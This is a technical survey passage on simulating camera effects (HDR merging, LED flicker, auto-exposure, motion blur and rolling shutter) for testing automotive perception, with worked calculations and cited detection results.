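High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors measure the same scene more than once. Earlier automotive sensors read three or four exposures of different lengths in a row. A split-pixel sensor has a large and a small photodetector in each pixel, and the small one saturates only in much brighter light. Some sensors also read the same photodetector twice, with high and low gain.

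To merge the measurements, a program divides each one by its exposure time and gain so that all are in the same units. It then averages them, with a weight of zero for saturated pixels. For the remaining pixels, the average has the least noise if each weight is the inverse of that measurement's variance.

If the example pixel takes a long exposure and a second one 16 times shorter, the short exposure saturates at 16 times as much light. This adds 20 log₁₀(16), or 24 dB, to the dynamic range, bringing it to about 94 dB. However, the SNR drops where the short exposure takes over. Just below saturation, the long exposure holds nearly 10,000 electrons and has an SNR of 100, or 40 dB. In slightly brighter light, only the short exposure is usable. It holds 625 electrons, so its SNR is 625/√634, or about 25 (28 dB). A third exposure, 16 times shorter again, would bring the range to almost 119 dB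 and cause a second drop of the same size.

In an image merged from several exposures, a bright wall can be noisier than a slightly darker one beside it. No single noise curve reproduces this, because in an ordinary raw image both noise and SNR only increase with brightness. The simulator has to clip and add noise to each exposure separately before merging them.

The SNR drop is deeper when the measurements are further apart in sensitivity. The small photodetector that Liu, Shah and Wandell model is 100 times less sensitive than the large one. If it collects 100 electrons at the point where the large one saturates, with the same read noise, its SNR is about 20 dB. Heat lowers the SNR further by adding dark current. In AutoSens' *An Interview with Radhika Arora, Senior Director, Product Management at onsemi*, onsemi puts the SNR of a typical hot split-diode sensor at around 20 dB and that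 of its own product above 30 dB. The 20 dB figure is plausible given the calculation above, though it comes from a competitor.

Merging exposures can also discard information that a detector could use. In 2024 Onzon, Bömer and colleagues built a detector that extracts features from each exposure separately and then combines them. Its mAP was 2.7 points higher than that of the same kind of detector on conventionally merged images. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested modulo sensors, whose pixels reset to zero when they fill up. The YOLOv10 detector performed about as well on images reconstructed from modulo data as on HDR images, and far better than on saturated ones.

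### Ghosting and LED flicker

Objects can move between one exposure and the next. *Multi-Exposure HDR Imaging* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of merging methods, treats the resulting double edges, called ghosting, as one of the main unsolved problems. If a 1-millisecond exposure follows directly after a 16-millisecond one, their midpoints are 8.5 milliseconds apart, and a car that crosses the image at 1,000 pixels per second moves 8.5 pixels between them. In the merged image, the car's sunlit bonnet comes from the short exposure and its dark tyres from the long one, so the two don't line up. To simulate this, a tester needs the scene at two different moments, so a single sharp photograph isn't enough.

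Many vehicles and traffic lights dim their light-emitting diode (LED) lamps by switching them on and off faster than people can notice, but this can appear as flicker on camera. If a lamp pulses 90 times a second and is lit for a tenth of each cycle, a cycle lasts 11 milliseconds and a pulse 1.1 milliseconds. An exposure of 1 millisecond at a random time overlaps a pulse only 19% of the time, so the lamp looks switched off in about four frames out of five. HDR sensors are vulnerable to this because a bright lamp saturates the long exposure, so the merged value comes from the short one.

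An exposure that lasts a lamp's full flicker cycle always includes a whole pulse. Gabriel Bowers, an engineer at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, told AutoSens, an automotive-imaging conference, that 90 Hz is about the lowest flicker frequency to expect, which calls for an exposure of 11 milliseconds. Newer sensors allow such long exposures in daylight by giving each pixel an extra capacitor to hold overflow charge. This design, known as LOFIC, reduces flicker but increases motion blur. A flicker simulation needs the frequency, pulse length and starting time of every lamp, as well as the start and length of every exposure. Switching lamps off at random in finished frames gives the right share of dark lamps but the wrong sequence, because real flicker often forms a regular beat with the frame rate.

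### Auto-exposure

Most cameras set exposure with a control loop that measures one frame, calculates a correction and applies it to a later frame. A simple version, which Onzon, Mannan and Heide used as a baseline, multiplies the exposure by half the maximum pixel value divided by the frame's mean. Their own controller splits the resulting exposure into time and gain. It lengthens the exposure time first, up to 15 milliseconds, because more light improves the SNR, and only then raises the gain.

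This loop responds slowly when a car leaves a tunnel. If every pixel is saturated, the mean equals the maximum, and the formula only halves the exposure, however bright the scene is. If an evenly lit scene suddenly becomes 100 times brighter, the first six frames are white, the seventh is somewhat too bright, and the eighth is correctly exposed. At 30 frames per second, the white frames last 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels nearly 7 metres. When the car enters a tunnel, the same formula can correct the whole error in one step, because a dark frame still has a measurable mean.

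Real controllers usually damp their corrections to avoid overreacting. Onzon, Mannan and Heide's controller is a neural network that predicts the best exposure for a detector. It limits each predicted change to a factor of ten and applies a tenth of it, on a logarithmic scale, in each frame. Even with perfect predictions, the controller would take 22 frames, or 0.7 seconds, to bring a hundredfold error within a factor of two at these settings.

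The controllers were tested on 400 pairs of simulated driving frames. In each pair, the first frame was too bright or too dark by a given factor, the controller corrected the exposure once without damping, and the detector was scored on the second frame. One baseline chooses the exposure that gives the strongest local contrast.

| Controller | mAP after a 1.5× error | After a 4× error | After a 10× error |
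|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 0.317 | 0.289 | 0.229 |
| Mean brightness | 0.309 | 0.300 | 0.268 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.341 | 0.334 |

The size of the error hardly mattered with the neural network. But the detector's training mattered more than the controller. With a detector trained only on ordinary images, the mean-brightness controller had an mAP of 0.189 even after the smallest error. The team also drove two cameras side by side through European cities and tunnels and annotated 3,140 frames from each. On those frames, the neural controller reached an mAP of 0.324 and the mean-brightness controller 0.288, so the advantage seen in simulation also appeared in real driving.

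Neither average shows what happens at a tunnel exit. Six white frames make up 0.03% of a ten-minute drive and barely affect its mAP, yet a car or pedestrian just outside the tunnel may be invisible in all of them. A tester should therefore score the frames around the transition separately. The exposure controller must also run inside the simulation, since each exposure depends on the frame before it. Simulators may also soon need more than one exposure time per frame. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) proposes a controller that sets a separate time for every block of 16 × 16 pixels.

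### Changing the exposure of an existing image

A common shortcut for simulating wrong exposure is to multiply the pixel values of a finished image. Because the image already has a tone curve applied, this doesn't scale the light by the same factor. With the display curve *y* = *x*^(1/2.2), a "50% brightness" filter that halves every pixel value corresponds to dividing the light by 4.6, not 2. Undoing the curve before multiplying fixes this, but it doesn't restore detail lost in the shadows and highlights.

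Suppose a cloud reaches 3 times the saturation level and the sky around it reaches 1.2 times. Both are stored as pure white. If the tester simulates a quarter of the exposure by scaling the stored image, both turn the same grey, at 0.25 of full scale. A real camera at that exposure would have recorded the cloud at 0.75 and the sky at 0.3, leaving the cloud clearly visible.

Brightening has a similar limit. A shadow pixel with 4 electrons from light and 3 electrons of read noise has an SNR of 1.1. Multiplying its value by 16 amplifies the signal and noise equally, so the SNR stays at 1.1. A real exposure 16 times longer would collect 64 electrons and reach an SNR of 7.5. If the ISP has already mapped the darkest values to zero, multiplication leaves them at zero.

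A correct simulation needs a source with a wider dynamic range than the camera it imitates, either a scene rendered in physical units or an HDR capture. Onzon, Mannan and Heide used captures from a 140 dB automotive sensor, each stored as three ordinary JPEG images of different brightness. They undid the tone curve of each JPEG, merged the three into one linear image and converted its values to the amount of light at each pixel. The remaining steps are the same as for adding noise to a finished photograph, and the chosen exposure time sets the number of electrons.

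A tester without an HDR sensor can bracket the scene by taking several photographs at different exposure times. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) uses brackets recorded by a moving platform to produce an image at any realistic exposure time, so that researchers can compare exposure controllers offline on the same drive. The program undoes the camera's response curve, scales the nearest suitable bracket by the ratio of exposure times and reapplies the curve. An earlier paper on the method, *Exposing the Unseen* (2023), recommends using a bracket with a longer exposure than the target, because the longer exposure has a higher SNR.

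Scaling down a longer exposure reduces its noise, so the tester must add the missing noise, as with any darkened raw image. The scaled image also keeps the longer exposure's motion blur, and the camera captures the bracketed exposures at slightly different times and positions.

### Sensor comparisons with ISETHDR

Liu, Shah and Wandell avoid these problems by starting from rendered light. Their 2,000 scenes show country roads with vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and animals. They rendered each scene four times, once each with light from the sky, headlights, streetlights and other lamps. Because light from separate sources adds up, a tester can turn day into night by reweighting the four images, without rendering again. The ISET software then models the lens, including the light it scatters, and the sensor.

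In the first comparison, they simulated a split-pixel sensor that read the large photodetector at high and low gain and the small one at low gain. The baseline used only the large photodetector at low gain. AP for cars was 0.39 with both sensors. AP for people rose from 0.224 to 0.244, which they did not consider a significant improvement.

Individual scenes showed a much larger difference. Inside a simulated tunnel, the large photodetector saturated around the exit, while the merged image kept detail inside and outside. In a night scene, headlight glare hid a motorcyclist in the ordinary image, but the small photodetector made the rider visible. Liu, Shah and Wandell conclude that an average over any collection can mask a sensor's value in the cases that matter. This is fair, but they show these scenes only as pictures and report no detection scores for them.

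In the second comparison, a clear filter, which admits about three times as much light, replaced one of the two green filters in each block. Separate neural networks, trained on simulated data, demosaiced and denoised the images from each sensor. On the night scenes, a detector trained on COCO reached an AP of 0.35 for cars with the clear pixels and 0.32 without them. This gain includes whatever the reconstruction networks contributed, so it may differ with a conventional ISP.

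The physical checks on these night scenes are limited. The team compared simulated images with photographs from a Google Pixel 4a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, and found that glare and saturation spread in a similar way. They compared the images by eye because it is hard to measure the light at every point of a moving night scene. The simulated scenes are also static, so the dataset can't show the ghosting or flicker that several exposures would cause in traffic.

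### Real camera settings and digital corruptions

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) present *ImageNet-ES*, a dataset that tests how well digital changes stand in for real camera settings. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the room lights on or off. The test set uses 27 manual combinations of ISO (250 to 16,000), shutter speed (1/4 to 1/1,000 of a second) and aperture (f/5 to f/16), plus auto-exposure. The brightest combination is about 160,000 times brighter than the darkest, so some photographs are almost entirely white or black.

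The team trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on different mixtures of images and measured its accuracy on the digital corruptions of ImageNet-C and on the new photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With digital alterations | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With real photographs at varied settings | 51.8% | 55.8% |
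| With both | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with digital alterations raised accuracy on digital corruptions by 6.4 points but did not improve it on real camera settings. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle bad exposure. Training on the real photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points, but part of that gain may come from using the same studio and screen for the training and test photographs. Digital alterations may also help more in other circumstances. A different ResNet-50, trained with similar alterations and on a larger dataset, scored 61.4% across the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the standard version, but the extra data may explain some or all of that difference.

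A later dataset, *ImageNet-ES Diverse*, replaces the screen with printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, took 192,000 photographs for it and tested twelve classifiers on both datasets. These are the average accuracies:

| Camera setting | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (ImageNet-ES Diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture files | 90.7% | 90.7% |
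| Auto-exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of the 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting for both datasets | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Photograph with the highest classifier confidence | 85.6% | 59.8% |

Auto-exposure did worse than the average manual setting on the screen but better on the prints. A bright screen in a dark room probably skews the camera's light-meter reading, so the screen result is weak evidence about auto-exposure in general. In both cases, a well-chosen setting was far better than the automatic one. The best photographs often looked too dark or too bright to people, so an exposure that looks wrong to a tester isn't necessarily hard for a network.

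In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods that adapt more recent image-text models to each test image by comparing altered copies of that image. To imitate other exposures, they added digital changes in brightness, hue and saturation. On the screen photographs taken with auto-exposure, accuracy fell with all seven methods, by between 0.3 and 8.1 points. On the prints, it changed by less than one point. When they instead combined predictions from five real camera settings chosen for each scene, accuracy reached 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the prints. With auto-exposure alone, no method exceeded 58.2% on the screen or 41.7% on the prints.

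These experiments measure whether digital changes help a network cope with real camera settings. They don't directly measure whether a network fails on the same images under digital changes as under real settings, which is what a tester needs to know. They also test classification of still pictures, so a quarter-second exposure only makes the picture brighter, whereas from a moving car it would smear the whole scene. The original pictures had already lost the detail in their clipped highlights before anyone displayed or printed them, and a print's white reflects only around a hundred times as much light as its black. The datasets can therefore show how a classifier responds to a badly exposed picture, but they contain nothing like the contrast between a tunnel wall and the sunlit road outside.

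## Motion blur and rolling shutter

When the camera or an object moves during the exposure, each point of the scene leaves a streak in the image. The length of the streak depends on how fast the point crosses the image. For sideways motion,

image speed = *f* *v* / *Z*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *v* the sideways speed relative to the camera and *Z* the distance. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a point 20 metres away that moves sideways at 10 metres per second covers 750 pixels per second. An exposure of 10 milliseconds smears it over 7.5 pixels. At a distance of 5 metres, the same motion gives a streak of 30 pixels.

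Rotation blurs near and far points alike. If a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels turns at 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second, the centre of its image moves at 1,500 × 0.5 = 750 pixels per second. When a car drives straight ahead, points in the image spread outwards from the spot it is heading for. Each point moves at *r* *v* / *Z*, where *r* is its distance from that spot in pixels, *v* is the car's speed and *Z* is the point's distance ahead of the camera. At 30 metres per second, a sign 20 metres ahead and 400 pixels from the spot moves at 600 pixels per second. An obstacle directly ahead hardly blurs because it is close to the spot.

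The auto-exposure loop usually sets the exposure time, so the same drive produces more blur at dusk than at noon. *Video shutter angle estimation using optical flow and linear blur* (Korčák and Matas, 2023) estimates the exposure fraction, which is the share of the frame interval during which the sensor collects light. The method relies on blur length being equal to the motion between two frames times this fraction, and the same relation can be used to check simulated video. At 30 frames per second, the example point moves 25 pixels between frames and a 10-millisecond exposure is a fraction of 0.3, which again gives a blur of 7.5 pixels. On 600 real clips with fractions from 0.015 to 0.36, the estimates were off by 0.039 on average. For the shortest exposures, the error was about three times the true value, so the check only works when the blur is clearly visible.

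### Ways to simulate blur

The fastest method convolves the whole image with one kernel, a small picture of the path a point takes during the exposure. A straight line simulates steady motion, and a wandering curve simulates a shaking hand. This works for small turns of the camera up, down or sideways, because they move all points by nearly the same amount. It is inaccurate for a camera on a moving car, where the kerb should blur more than the buildings behind it and a vehicle keeping pace with the car should stay sharp.

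A tester can instead give each object its own kernel. *Assessing the Role of Datasets in the Generalization of Motion Deblurring Methods* (2022) does this with the segmented objects in COCO photographs. If the distance at every pixel is known, a program can also compute the kernels from the image-speed formula. The edges of objects are harder to blur correctly. If a passing car covers a pixel for 30% of the exposure, that pixel should record 30% car and 70% background, but the photograph doesn't contain the background hidden by the car. The program has to fill in that background, or it will leave a hard edge or a halo around the car that no camera would produce.

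Averaging the frames of a high-speed video gets these edges right, since every frame shows the correct object in front. The GoPro dataset, a standard deblurring benchmark, was made by averaging video shot at 240 frames per second. At that rate, the example point moves 3.1 pixels between frames. With a 1-millisecond exposure, each frame records only 0.75 pixels of that motion, and the average shows a row of faint copies instead of a smooth streak.

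Exposing each frame for the whole interval closes the gaps, as *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (2024) did with its own 240-frame video. But then every source frame already has 3 pixels of blur. According to *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026), the "sharp" reference images in GoPro and similar datasets often contain such leftover blur. Most researchers fill the gaps with interpolated frames instead.

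Motion blur must be averaged before the tone curve is applied. Suppose a white road marking at full scale covers a pixel for a quarter of the exposure, and dark asphalt at 1% of full scale covers it for the rest. The mean light is 0.26, which the tone curve turns into 0.54. Averaging after the tone curve gives only 0.34, which corresponds to little more than a third of the correct light. *Unblur-SLAM* (2026) therefore averages in linear colour space, and *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) averages reconstructed raw data.

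Neither approach can restore highlights that were clipped in the source frames. Suppose a headlight is 50 times brighter than the saturation level and sweeps over a dark pixel for a twentieth of the exposure. The pixel receives 2.5 times the light needed to saturate it, so a real camera records a white streak. In the source frames the headlight is clipped to 1, so the average is only 0.05, which is dark grey after the tone curve. An HDR source avoids this clipping, as it does for simulated exposure changes.

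Rendering over the exposure avoids all these faults. The ray tracer assigns each light ray a time within the exposure and places the objects where they are at that time. In the ISET system, Liu and colleagues define a start and an end position for each moving object, so cars moving at different speeds and in different directions each blur correctly. The same rays pass through the lens model, and the sensor model is applied afterwards. However, this method needs a complete three-dimensional scene, and a straight path between two positions doesn't describe vibration.

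### Comparisons with real blur

In *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) put two sensors behind one lens to find out which of these errors matter. One sensor took a photograph with a 100-millisecond exposure while the other took nine sharp frames of 5 milliseconds each. This produced 13,358 real blurred images, each with the sharp frames needed to synthesize the same blur. They trained the same deblurring network on different versions of this data and tested it on real blur.

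| Training images | PSNR on real blur (dB) |
|---|---|
| Nine frames, averaged after the tone curve | 30.12 |
| Nine frames, averaged in linear light | 30.90 |
| 65 frames after interpolation, linear light | 30.20 |
| Nine frames, linear light, Gaussian noise added | 31.69 |
| 65 frames, linear light, Gaussian noise added | 31.77 |
| As above, with simulated saturation | 31.83 |
| As above, with shot and read noise sent through an ISP | 32.06 |
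| Real blurred photographs | 32.53 |

In a test by Rim and colleagues, interpolating frames to fill the visible gaps between them made the result worse at first. Averaging 65 frames removes noise that a real exposure would keep. Once they added noise, interpolation improved the result by only 0.08 dB, while adding the noise improved it by about 1.6 dB. Simulating saturation helped little on average but added 0.19 dB on images with clipped highlights.

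Blurring each image with a single kernel can work well if the simulation also models the rest of the camera. Rim and colleagues convolved sharp GoPro frames with random shake kernels, then added saturation, noise and the processing of a Sony camera. A deblurring network trained on these images scored 30.75 dB on RealBlur, a set of real low-light photographs from that camera, compared with 30.79 dB after training on RealBlur itself. One kernel per image was probably enough because a shaking camera blurs most of a still scene in much the same way. On real blur from a different camera, adding the Sony noise and processing lowered the score from 30.31 to 29.72 dB, so these settings don't carry over.

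*iPhoneBlur* (2026) also suggests that the camera matters. Deblurring networks trained on GoPro images lose between 6.1 and 7.1 dB on its blurred phone images. The phone images are themselves averages of video frames, so the loss comes from a change of camera, processing and motion, and doesn't measure the difference between synthetic and real blur.

Tests of perception still rely on artificial blur. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) blurs drone video artificially before running a detector on it. *SSMB* (2026), on detecting keypoints (distinctive spots that software can match between images), uses synthetic blur kernels because no benchmark of real motion-blurred images exists for that task. New collections of real blur serve other tasks. *GS-RealBlur* (2026) offers 13,209 pairs of blurred and sharp images for deblurring, and *BOCCHI* (Chen et al., 2026) provides 633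 photographs from five cameras with hand-drawn outlines of the blurred areas.

### Blur and object detection

The most detailed study of blur and detection is an older paper, *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020). Sayed and Brostow blurred the 5,000 validation images of COCO with simulated camera shake and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on them. Their blur kernels follow a random path, which can be erratic, back-and-forth or nearly straight. They set the exposure by cutting the path off after a given share of its length. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

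| Share of the path | Original detector | Deblurring first | Detector trained on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sharp) | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.565 |
| 1/25 | 0.510 | 0.492 | 0.549 |
| 1/10 | 0.326 | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| 1/5 | 0.158 | 0.303 | 0.469 |
| 1/2 | 0.088 | 0.127 | 0.376 |
| Full | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.314 |

The full path is 96 long, presumably in pixels. The 7.5-pixel streak from the driving example would then lie between the two shortest exposures, where the original detector loses 13% and 44% of its score. The supplement prints identical figures for all three kinds of path, so they can't show which kind does the most harm. Training on blurred images helped far more than deblurring. The best system estimated the kind of blur and then chose a specialised detector. It scored 0.359 on the longest exposure and lost nothing on sharp images.

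Part of the measured drop in detection score comes from misaligned labels. If a shake path starts at the centre of the kernel and moves right, the blurred object shifts right but its labelled box does not. The blur filters of ImageNet-C and its COCO version have this flaw. Sayed and Brostow correct it by shifting each kernel so that its average position is at the centre. On the longest exposure, a detector trained with uncentred kernels scored 0.257, compared with 0.314 for one trained with centred kernels.

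The size of a centred box still has to be chosen. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide with 7.5 pixels of sideways blur fills a width of 27.5 pixels. If the detector outlines the visible smear and the label keeps the sharp outline, the IoU is 0.73, which is a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but a miss at 0.75. With 25 pixels of blur, the IoU is 0.44, a miss at both thresholds even though the detector found the person. Sayed and Brostow therefore also tried boxes that cover every place the object occupied during the exposure. A detector trained and scored on these larger boxes reached 0.384 on the longest exposure. Part of the gain over 0.314 comes from the change in task, because larger boxes are easier to overlap.

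The right label depends on how the detection will be used. An expanded box suits a test of whether the detector finds a pedestrian at all. A tracker needs the position at a known time, and by the end of a long exposure the object has moved past the middle of the smear. A program can compute an expanded box for an object of any shape by blurring the object's mask with the same kernel and drawing a box around the result, as *Egocentric Human-Object Interaction Detection Exploiting Synthetic Data* (2022) does.

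Sayed and Brostow also tested on real photographs from RealBlur. The photographs have no object labels, so a stronger detector generated labels from the sharp version of each one. The original detector scored 0.424 on the sharp photographs and 0.290 on the blurred ones, a relative loss of 32%. This is between the losses from the two shortest simulated exposures, which suggests that the longer exposures produce more severe blur than ordinary hand shake. The detector trained on synthetic blur scored 0.356 on the blurred photographs, recovering about half of the loss.

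Deblurring first improved the scores on most of the synthetic images and raised AP from 0.244 to 0.318 on REDS, a set of averaged video frames, but it did not help at all on the real blur in RealBlur (0.288). On GoPro it severely lowered the scores for blurred and sharp frames alike, so something other than blur must have caused the drop. Deblurring networks have improved since 2020, so the RealBlur result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a good reason to test any such remedy on real blur.

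### Rolling-shutter geometry

Many cameras expose and read their rows one after another. If each row starts 20 microseconds after the one above, an object 200 rows tall takes 4 milliseconds to record. If the object moves sideways at 750 pixels per second, its lowest row is 3 pixels out of line with its highest, and an upright post appears to lean. Over a full frame of 1,080 rows, the readout takes 21.6 milliseconds and the shift grows to 16 pixels. Shortening the exposure to 1 millisecond reduces the blur to 0.75 pixels but doesn't change the lean.

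The position of a moving point in the frame follows from one condition: the camera records the point at the moment when the row being read meets the point's path. For a point that starts at (*x*₀, *y*₀) when readout begins and moves at a steady (*u*, *w*) pixels per second,

*t* = *y*₀*τ* / (1 − *wτ*),  *x* = *x*₀ + *ut*,  *y* = *y*₀ + *wt*

where *τ* is the time per row and *y* counts rows from the top. Sideways motion skews an object. Downward motion stretches it, because the object keeps moving away from the advancing readout, and upward motion squashes it. At 750 pixels per second the stretch is 1.5%, so a 200-row object becomes 203 rows tall. If the camera rolls about its viewing direction, straight lines bend.

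*Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras* (Meingast, Geyer and Sastry) derives the general version of this projection and suggests ignoring the shutter when its effect is below one pixel, since feature positions are rarely more precise than that. For a person 1.7 metres tall who moves sideways at 10 metres per second relative to the example camera, the lean falls below one pixel at about 28 metres. The lean shrinks with the square of the distance, because a more distant person moves more slowly in the image and covers fewer rows. Across the whole frame, the effect stays below one pixel only if the image moves slower than 46 pixels per second, a speed that even a slow turn of the camera exceeds.

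Row time varies widely between cameras. Meingast and colleagues measured about 290 microseconds on an early webcam-type camera at 15 frames per second, while the camera used for *Direct Sparse Odometry with Rolling Shutter* (2018) had a row time of about 33 microseconds. To measure row time, Meingast and colleagues removed the lens and pointed the sensor at a light flashing at a known rate, which produced bright and dark bands across the rows. They then divided the time between flashes by the number of rows from one bright band to the next. Some phones report their readout time to software, as *Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) notes.

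### Building a rolling-shutter frame

A global shutter exposes all rows at once. To build a rolling-shutter frame from global-shutter images, a program takes the first row from an image at the time of the first row, the second row from an image one row time later, and so on. *RS-NeRF* (2024) uses the same rule in its camera model. A 1,080-row frame needs 1,080 images, but taking a block of rows from each image reduces that number. For motion of 750 pixels per second, a new image every 1.3 milliseconds keeps the error within one pixel, which requires 17 images for the frame. Video at 240 frames per second supplies only about five images while the frame is read out, so objects break into visible steps where the blocks meet.

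Simulators that reconstruct real drives can avoid the extra images. *SplatAD* (2024) represents a street as millions of soft coloured blobs. It uses the motion of the camera and of the object each blob belongs to to calculate how fast the blob crosses the image, then shifts the blob according to when each row is captured. It also learns the offset between the recorded timestamp and the middle of the exposure.

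The shift is an approximation made in the image. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Patakin, Shirokov and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the capture time for each point. The capture time depends on the row in which the point lands, and that row depends on the capture time, so the program starts with a guess and refines it, usually in a few steps. The paper's simulator, XSIM, reproduces unseen camera views from the Waymo driving dataset at 29.8 dB, compared with 27.1 dB for SplatAD. XSIM differs from SplatAD in several other ways, so the shutter model may account for little of that gain. Both simulators assume constant velocities while the frame is being read.

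Blur and rolling shutter use the same sequence of sharp images in different ways. As *Scanline-Aware Animatable Gaussian Avatars from Rolling-Shutter Videos* (2026) puts it, blur averages the images and a rolling shutter selects among them. A real camera does both, and *Gaussian Splatting on the Move* (2024) combines them in one equation. With the exposure measured from its start, it becomes

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *g*( (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *L*(*x*, *y*, *t*₀ + *yτ* + *s*) d*s* )

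Here *L* is the light at a pixel at a given time, *T* is the exposure time, *t*₀ is the time when the first row's exposure starts, and *g* is the tone curve. Each row averages the light over its own time window. The equation omits clipping and noise, which should be applied after the integral and before *g*.

At constant speed, adding the blur and the skew separately gives nearly the same image as simulating them together, but under vibration the blur varies from row to row. Suppose a bracket shakes the camera 50 times a second, moving the image 3 pixels to either side, and the exposure lasts 5 milliseconds. Rows exposed as the image passes its middle position blur over 4.2 pixels, while rows exposed around a turning point, 5 milliseconds later, blur over 0.9 pixels. One frame then contains sharp and smeared bands as well as wavy edges, and the bands move from frame to frame. Applying one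 blur kernel to a skewed image can't reproduce these bands.

### Pedestrian detection with a rolling shutter

Hu, Datta and colleagues tested in *Let's Roll* (2023) whether a detector needs images corrected for rolling shutter. They rendered 40 street scenes in Unreal Engine 5 at 32,400 frames per second, which gives 1,080 frames in one thirtieth of a second. They used the first frame as the global-shutter image and built the rolling-shutter image from one row of each frame. Pedestrians moved at up to 2 metres per second in one dataset and ten times faster in another. For each speed and shutter type, they trained the detectors YOLOv8 and DETR on 800 images and tested them on 100.

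| Detector and speed | mAP at IoU 0.5, global | mAP at IoU 0.5, rolling | mAP at IoU 0.5–0.95, global | mAP at IoU 0.5–0.95, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DETR, normal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv8, fast | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DETR, fast | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

At the lenient threshold, the shutter made almost no difference to the scores, and Hu and colleagues conclude that coarse detection needs no correction. Rolling-shutter scores were clearly lower at stricter thresholds, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the distorted shapes making exact boxes harder to predict.

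The distortion is too small to explain the drop. With the example lens and this dataset's row time, a person walking at 2 metres per second, 10 metres away, leans by 2.4 pixels, while the body is about 75 pixels wide. The boxes with and without the lean would still have an IoU of about 0.97. At ten times the speed the lean would be 24 pixels, so the gap between the shutters should grow if distortion were the cause, but it shrinks from 0.16 to 0.13 for YOLOv8 and from 0.12 to 0.05 for DETR.

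The labels are a more likely cause. The game engine generated the boxes for the global-shutter images, while people drew the boxes for the rolling-shutter images by hand. The hand-drawn training boxes were on average 29% smaller than the generated ones at normal speed, but only 4% smaller at high speed. A YOLOv8 trained only on COCO scored 0.12 on the normal-speed global-shutter set and 0.67 on its rolling-shutter counterpart. A lean of a few pixels can't make pedestrians that much easier to detect, so the two sets of boxes must follow different rules. A fairer test would build the labels the same way as the images, taking each row of a pedestrian's mask from the matching frame and drawing a box around the result.

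The finding about coarse detection is more secure, since it held even for the fast pedestrians. But it applies to detectors trained on rolling-shutter images. In a mixed test of slow and fast pedestrians, YOLOv8's mAP on rolling-shutter images at the lenient threshold was 0.82 after training on rolling-shutter images and 0.63 after training on global-shutter ones. The different labels probably explain part of that gap too. The dataset also leaves out motion blur, and the cameras apparently stood still. On a moving car, the whole scene shifts while the camera reads the frame.

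### Position, depth and visual odometry

With a rolling shutter, a bounding box can match the image perfectly and still give the wrong position for the frame's timestamp. If the timestamp marks the first row and row 900 is read 18 milliseconds later, an object at row 900 moving at 10 metres per second will have moved 18 centimetres in between. A test of two-dimensional boxes can't detect this error because the label moves with the object. To test position in space, the simulator has to record when the camera read each object.

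Stereo depth is more sensitive to timing errors. With the example focal length and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a point 20 metres away has a disparity (sideways offset between the images) of 22.5 pixels. If one camera starts a millisecond late and the point moves sideways at 10 metres per second, the disparity changes by 0.75 pixels and the measured distance by about 67 centimetres. Two cameras that read the same rows at the same time avoid this error, even with a rolling shutter.

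Velocity estimates can be more accurate when cameras read their rows in opposite directions. In *Readout Geometry and Velocity Risk in Rolling-Shutter Rigs under Clock Uncertainty* (November 2026), Tian, Liu and Ma simulated a robot with a calibrated camera pair and two further cameras whose positions and clocks were not exactly known. The error in estimated velocity was about 0.36 metres per second when the two further cameras scanned in the same direction and 0.23 when they scanned in opposite directions. A clock error can look like a change in velocity when the scan directions match, and opposite directions make the two easier to tell apart. The simulations used 12 matched points with 0.1 pixels of noise instead of complete images, so real errors would probably be larger. A simulated rig needs the correct scan direction and clock offset for every camera.

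Rolling shutter most clearly harms visual odometry, which estimates the camera's path from its images. *Rolling-Shutter Modelling for Direct Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2019) compares global and rolling shutters on ten pairs of similar real recordings, with six runs for each. A method without a shutter model was stable on the global-shutter images but mostly failed on the rolling-shutter ones. A version that modelled the shutter did about as well on rolling-shutter images as the original did on global-shutter ones. *Direct Sparse Odometry with Rolling Shutter*, which uses images without motion sensors, found a milder effect. The uncorrected method often finished the route but drifted, and after several laps it placed the same edges in clearly different positions.

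Rolling-shutter skew affects odometry more than detection because odometry adds up many small movements. A skew of a few pixels barely changes a pedestrian's bounding box, but the same skew in every frame looks like a turn or sideways movement that never happened. *GaVS* (2025), a video stabilisation method, still starts by using gyroscope data to realign each frame in blocks of rows, because uncorrected distortion disturbs its estimate of the camera's path.

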